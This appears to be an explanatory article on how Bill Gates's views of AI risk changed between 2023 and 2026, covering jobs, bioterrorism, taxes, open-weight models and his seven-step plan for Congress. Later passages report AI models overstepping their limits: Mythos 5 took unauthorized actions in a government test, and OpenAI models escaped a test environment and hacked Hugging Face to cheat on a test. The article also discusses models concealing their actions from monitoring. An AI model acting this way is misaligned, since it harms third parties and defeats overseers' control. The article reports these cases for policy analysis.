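Nuclear weapons are the only precedent in Gates's essay for a danger on the scale of extinction. He credited the system that limits their spread with preventing all-out nuclear war. That record is less reassuring than it looks, because few people would be left to discuss it if the system had failed. Bombs also need rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew a more demanding lesson from the same history in the center's press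 release. He said that countries had cooperated to reduce the nuclear risk and that AI would need as much effort. Gates's proposal for an international agency fits that lesson better than his essay's confident title does.

Using AI to defend against AI works well for software, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. It works less well in biology, because even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients. Gates mentioned bioterrorism only once in the essay, as a reason not to pause AI development.

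That reason is also weaker than it seems. The March letter called for developers to stop building anything more advanced than GPT-4, and criminals could not have built such a model themselves. A pause would have delayed better tools for both attackers and defenders, and defenders could have kept using the models they had. Gates had a better case if he meant that rival companies or countries would ignore a pause.

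### What the essay leaves out

Gates limited the essay to dangers that already existed or soon would. He did not deal with an AI that, unlike "today's purpose-built AIs", could learn any subject. He asked what would happen if a super AI's goals conflicted with humanity's but did not answer, saying that such questions should not come at the expense of more immediate ones.

This was a legitimate choice of subject, but Gates claimed more in the title than he supported in the essay. He showed at most that people can manage some of AI's risks. "Purpose-built" was also an odd description of GPT-4, which had answered both biology questions and a question about what to say to a father with a sick child. And Gates never mentioned that he had just signed a statement about extinction. An outside editor would very likely have asked him to reconcile that statement with the essay.

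Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, pointed out in TIME that leaving out the longer-term risks did not necessarily mean Gates took them lightly, since he had signed the statement. But Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, wrote that Gates was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, although he had only set them aside.

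Henshall also named two omissions that are harder to excuse. Workers in Kenya had done outsourced work for OpenAI in difficult conditions for less than $2 an hour, and the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers had just sued OpenAI and Meta for using their books without consent. Both problems already existed in July 2023, so they fell within the limits Gates had set himself. Both also involved OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, and Henshall reminded readers that Gates had a lot at stake in AI.

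Musk's criticism was blunter. Pringle recalled that Musk had responded to one of Gates's earlier essays by writing that Gates's understanding of AI "was limited. Still is." This was an insult rather than an argument, and Musk had himself signed the call for a pause and soon started his own AI company.

### "Optimism with footnotes"

Gates was still an optimist when he published his annual letter, *The Year Ahead*, on 9 January 2026, but his optimism came "with footnotes". The letter, which Pringle reproduced, centres on three questions: whether a richer world will be more generous, whether it will spread the innovations that reduce inequality, and whether it will limit the disruption AI causes. The rise in child deaths, rather than AI, upset him most.

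But he now expected AI to change society more than anything else humans have made, and to bring challenges "very different from past innovations". This undercuts the first premise of his 2023 argument. Instead of five risks, he now named use by "bad actors" and disruption to jobs as the two big challenges of the next decade.

Gates had mentioned bioterrorism only in passing in 2023, but it was now his main example of misuse. He judged that a non-government group designing a weapon with open-source AI tools was a greater risk than a natural pandemic. On jobs, he wrote that AI already made software developers at least twice as efficient. He acknowledged that cheaper code might increase the demand for code, as cheaper computing had done for computing, but he thought AI was already starting to disrupt the demand for developers. He expected the wider effect on jobs to grow over the next five years,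 and suggested a shorter working week or keeping AI out of some areas.

Gates did not include loss of control as one of the two challenges, even though he also wrote that there was no upper limit on how intelligent AI would become and that it would not level off before passing human ability. If he believed that, he should have spent at least a paragraph explaining what would keep such systems under control.

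Gates based his remaining optimism on two human qualities, foresight and care for others. But the letter includes a case in which foresight was not enough. He recalled warning in a 2015 talk, five years before the Covid pandemic, that the world was not ready for one. Governments still did not prepare, and Gates wrote that proper preparation would have dramatically reduced the suffering.

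## The view that the world is unprepared for AI

By August 2026 Gates was much less confident that governments would prepare in time. In his essay of 26 August, he called for a plan to ensure that AI does more good than harm. He told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

Scrutiny of his past contacts with Jeffrey Epstein had already led Gates to withdraw from the keynote at an AI summit in New Delhi in February that year. The Gates Foundation told Fortune (2026) that he did so to keep attention on the summit's priorities. According to GeekWire, when asked in August whether the matter could weaken his message, he compared it to Microsoft's antitrust trial and his divorce, which had also made it harder for him to speak out.

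### What changed his mind

Gates was shocked by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he told the New York Times such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am". He ranks the moment with his first sight of a graphical interface in 1980 and the GPT-4 demonstration in 2022. His experience is first-hand evidence, but only about programming. Progress may be slower in nursing or law, because nobody can check a nurse's or a lawyer's judgement as quickly as a computer can test code.

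He also says that the industry has ignored its own warning signs, and that the heads of AI companies are worried in private but keep quiet while they raise money. Outsiders cannot check what these leaders say in private, but within weeks some of them were saying similar things in public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its most advanced work, and Altman said that safety had to progress together with capabilities (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*).

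Writing the essay made Gates more worried. "It's very unnatural for me to think that innovation may be a net negative," he told GeekWire, adding that it would be one if people managed it badly.

### The four premises

Gates's case starts from the claim that AI can replace human thinking. Americans took generations to move from farming to office work, and the new jobs needed human minds. Because AI can do the thinking too, Gates expects workers who lose one kind of job to find few openings elsewhere. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), long extracts from the essay in an Italian newspaper, he argues that the decisive moment will come when AI does a job with almost no errors, because companies will then have no reason to pay a person to supervise it.

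The usual objection is that past technologies also looked as if they would end work, but created more of it. Gates knows this history and told the New York Times that his view was "a hell of a claim". *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint, repeats his January point that cheaper software can create new demand for engineers, as long as people remain better than AI at tasks such as design. He therefore disagrees with the optimists mostly about how long people will stay better at something that employers will pay for.

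His second premise is that AI will change work quickly. Personal computers took about 20 years to do so, but AI runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Competition should speed adoption, since a company that cuts its prices by automating puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. The premise is plausible for office work but weaker for manual work, where Gates expects robots to start competing with people in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. He was too optimistic about robots in 2015, and robots, unlike software, have to be built and delivered before they can replace anyone.

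The third premise is that AI is crossing the danger thresholds at which people in the field used to say they would stop and think. Gates lists five: AI making it easier to build a bioweapon, AI making it easier to launch a cyberattack, people becoming emotionally dependent on machines, large numbers of jobs disappearing, and developers losing control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he told GeekWire.

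Gates's complaint that companies are going "full speed ahead" is too strong. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April because the model could launch cyberattacks, and later halted some training after Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a British government test. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice in less than three months. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and Gates thinks competitors cannot rely on one another to pause.

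The last premise is that no government has a plan. In June, President Trump signed an order that invites AI companies to let officials test their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. The order rules out making the tests a condition of release. Gates said "the whole thing seems so empty to me," asking what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

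Gates's claim that there is "no plan" leaves out a good deal of existing law if taken literally. The European Union adopted a broad AI act in 2024, and Gates notes that China restricts AI companion apps and bans designs that foster emotional dependence. His claim is more defensible if it means that no government has a plan, backed by money and legal powers, that covers jobs, security and children together.

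### Evidence on jobs

Employment figures so far support Gates's concern for young workers more than his forecast that many jobs will disappear for good. Researchers at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab found that in August 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. A year earlier the gap was 15%. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who cited these figures in a reply to Gates, said the damage was arriving "as jobs that never get posted" instead of as layoffs.

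The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of those jobs. Some young people may have moved into less exposed work, which would widen the gap without putting anyone out of a job. But the gap has grown, and Gates notes that older colleagues in the same jobs have not suffered a similar fall. That is roughly what one would expect if companies stop hiring beginners before dismissing experienced staff.

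The wider economy looks much more stable. The Stanford researchers see no displacement of workers across the economy, and American unemployment was 4.1% in July, compared with roughly 25% in 1933, a figure Gates mentions in his essay. A June review by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, also found that large-scale job losses had so far been limited, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era*. The blog adds that AI can perform many of a lawyer's or librarian's tasks without being able to replace the lawyer or librarian.

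Gates accepts that the effect is still small, but he argues in a letter to Congress that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late" (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). This is a good argument for cheap precautions such as better job statistics and retraining, which would be useful even if he is wrong, but a weaker one for keeping machines out of whole occupations, which would be expensive if the jobs were never in danger.

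### Which danger comes first

The August essay groups the risks under three headings: lost jobs, more powerful criminals and governments, and harm to children and relationships. On children, Gates recalls that he had few friends as a boy and had to work hard at his social skills. He doubts he would have bothered if an AI companion had been available, since these programs "never get mad at you" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*).

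The essay mentions loss of control only briefly, but Gates was more alarmed about it in interviews. He told GeekWire that he had expected it to be many years away and that "we're seeing lack of control" already. He cited Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who had said that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems and that advanced models could work against them.

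A month later, Gates put misuse first. On *Meet the Press* on 27 September, he said that AI was powerful enough "to drive events that cause a billion deaths". Two days later he told a New York Times podcast that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions. He described misuse as the imminent risk and loss of control as a longer-term one. Tech Brew reported that he believed the risk of bioterrorism is about 50 times that of a natural pandemic. This figure can only be a personal judgement, because there is no series of past AI-assisted attacks to calculate it from.

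At an Axios summit on 3 December, Gates said he saw no imminent risk of AI taking off by itself. But he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years, and hoped they would get the United States to "wake up" (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now*).

These statements are compatible if "lack of control" in August meant that models sometimes disobey, and "taking off" in December meant that they escape human control altogether. But Greenblatt was warning about the second, more serious possibility, and Gates used that warning to explain why he was no longer confident that the danger was distant. He seems to have become less worried about it during the autumn, just as several people inside the industry grew more worried. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to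 self-improving superintelligence". Coxon was criticizing the companies, but anyone who accepts the charge will think that Gates has his priorities in the wrong order.

There is also evidence against part of his reasoning. In September he said that AI could not yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. But OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. The models gained unauthorized access to computers, although they did not need to resist a shutdown to do so.

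The order of these risks matters because their remedies differ. Records of what users ask for can expose a person who wants to make a pathogen, but they are less useful against a model that knows it is being monitored and conceals what it is doing. One argument for Gates's order is that misuse requires no further advance in AI, only a few people with bad intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, also treated catastrophic loss of control as much less certain than misuse. However, it came out in February, five months before OpenAI's disclosure. Putting misuse first is defensible for now, but it does not justify delaying work on loss of control.

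### New institutions and cooperation with China

Gates's highest priority is creating new public bodies. Each country would have one that could set priorities across government departments, because a labour ministry may understand unemployment but not the safety of AI models. An international organization would deal with risks that cross borders. He wants it to combine elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. As a first step, he proposes that the countries that host the leading developers meet now to agree on shared norms.

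Etzioni, who teaches at the University of Washington, points out that Gates says these bodies will take years to build but also that the world cannot afford to move slowly. Etzioni would rather use regulators that already have legal powers. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI in diagnosis, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud. Gates replies that the slowness is a reason to begin at once. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, since existing agencies could act while governments design new ones, as Etzioni says.

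Rivalry is the harder problem. In 2023 Gates opposed a pause, arguing that "you definitely want the good guys to have strong AI" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). He now says he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI globally, but he does not expect one. He asks instead for cooperation with China and others on cyber and biological risks, with progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. This narrower goal is more realistic than a general slowdown, because an engineered epidemic would endanger both the US and China, whichever was ahead in AI.

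### Human Reserved work

*Human Reserved* is Gates's name for work that machines could do but that society decides to keep for people. He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. The idea came partly from watching carers look after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease and died in 2020.

Gates gives two reasons for reserving a job for people. Some work ought to come from a person, such as telling a patient that an illness is incurable. Other work supports people who could not easily do anything else, such as a 55-year-old builder who would not find care work fulfilling. Some jobs might be reserved only temporarily, with AI phased in over years or decades. In teaching and mental health care, a person would stay in charge and use AI as a tool. Gates has discussed with Claude how to raise the reserved share of work to 40%, with shorter working days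 and earlier retirement to spread the jobs among more people.

Etzioni accepts the first reason but rejects the second, because protecting jobs for people with nowhere else to go makes the service more expensive. His stronger objection is that there may be nobody to do the reserved work. American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government projects about 765,000 openings for them annually through 2034. If only people may provide care, families who can pay more will get it and others will go without. The shortage is real, although Etzioni has an interest in the question because he sits on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for older people.

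It is also the reason Gates gives for bringing AI into African clinics. He could consistently reserve nursing for humans in Seattle and not in rural Rwanda only if the rules depended on how many workers each place has. Gates admits he does not know who should decide what to reserve, how to stop companies from cheating, or what should happen to trade when one country allows robots to make a product and another does not.

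### Taxes on tokens and robots

An American employer who hires a worker pays payroll taxes on the wages every year, while one who buys a robot can usually deduct the cost immediately. Gates wants to correct this by taxing robots and *tokens*, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. The taxes would slow automation a little and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net as income tax revenue fell. He would exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper.

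Gates first proposed the robot tax in 2017, and the economist Lawrence Summers objected within weeks in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (2017). Summers asked why anyone would tax robots but not word processors or airport check-in kiosks, which also save labour, and doubted that officials could tell labour-saving machines from those that help workers. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, he argued, society should take the extra output and use other taxes to compensate the losers. He added that a tax in one country might push production abroad.

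Gates concedes that the tax is inefficient, but argues that work has a value beyond the wage and that a society made richer by AI will "be able to afford a little inefficiency". His reply does not resolve the problem of definition, but it does answer the point about output, since compensation replaces a worker's income but not the work itself.

Etzioni supports the robot tax but thinks a token tax would fall on the wrong uses of AI. A class learning calculus from an AI tutor may use far more tokens than a model that replaces a 40-person call centre. Token prices also fall too fast for either a percentage tax or a fixed charge to work well. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance dropped from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. A 10% tax would have raised $2 per million tokens at the start and less than a cent at the end, while a fixed $2 charge would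 have made the tokens almost 30 times as expensive by then. Users could also avoid the tax by running models on their own computers or buying from abroad. Etzioni's alternative, equal tax treatment of workers and machines, looks like the better way to get what Gates wants.

### Open-weight models

Gates wants limits on open-weight models as well as mandatory monitoring of models that can design new molecules. In his December letter he asked Congress to ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. In practice, a company could no longer publish the weights of such a model. It would have to host the model on computers it controls, where it can refuse dangerous requests and keep records for the authorities.

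Open-weight models have advantages. Researchers and small companies can use them without permission, a hospital can keep patients' data on its own machines, and defenders can use them to find flaws in their own software. Banning them would also leave a few large companies in control of the strongest systems, although Gates warns that AI will concentrate power where it already exists.

Gates answers that nobody has separated the harmful abilities from the useful ones, and that attackers are gaining new capabilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses. He told the New York Times that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of models that could help unleash a pandemic. The biological case is more convincing because defence is slower there than in software. But an American ban would not bind Chinese developers, and nobody can recall weights that people have already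 downloaded. The proposal therefore depends heavily on cooperation with China, which Gates considers very difficult.

### The open letter to Congress

On 4 December 2026, Gates proposed seven steps for members of the next Congress to take in their first 100 days, starting in January. Fried called this a rare request for specific domestic laws from someone whose political work had mostly concerned global health. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) listed the steps in Gates's order, and Marsano and Fried reported further details.

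| Step | What Gates wants Congress to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use AI in its own work, for instance to analyse bills and budgets |
| 2 | Fund trials of AI in public services, while keeping human help available |
| 3 | Create one office in the executive branch to direct AI policy across agencies |
| 4 | Track job losses, start retraining now, favour employment over automation in tax law, and consider reserving jobs such as teaching |
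| 5 | Make companies share safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models and report serious incidents; ban releases with removable safeguards; give regulators powers of enforcement |
| 6 | Set federal standards for AI companions that minors use, with age checks and a ban on designs intended to replace human relationships |
| 7 | Strengthen cyber and biological defences and build an AI-based early warning system |

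The fifth step would replace the voluntary testing that Gates called empty. He had complained that the White House framework named no threshold, but the fifth step also lacks one because it does not define "sufficiently powerful."

Gates also endorsed recent proposals by Amodei and by Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman. The main demand they share is binding rules for the most powerful models. Gates had already called for such rules in August, although he also wrote then that AI companies should not "lead the charge" on solutions.

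Many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation, according to an AFP report in TechCentral.ie (2026). They can fairly object that delay also harms people, including patients who would have benefited from a new drug. Gates's first two steps would speed up the use of AI, and he argues that without solutions "some groups will push for stopping AI development and deployment altogether".
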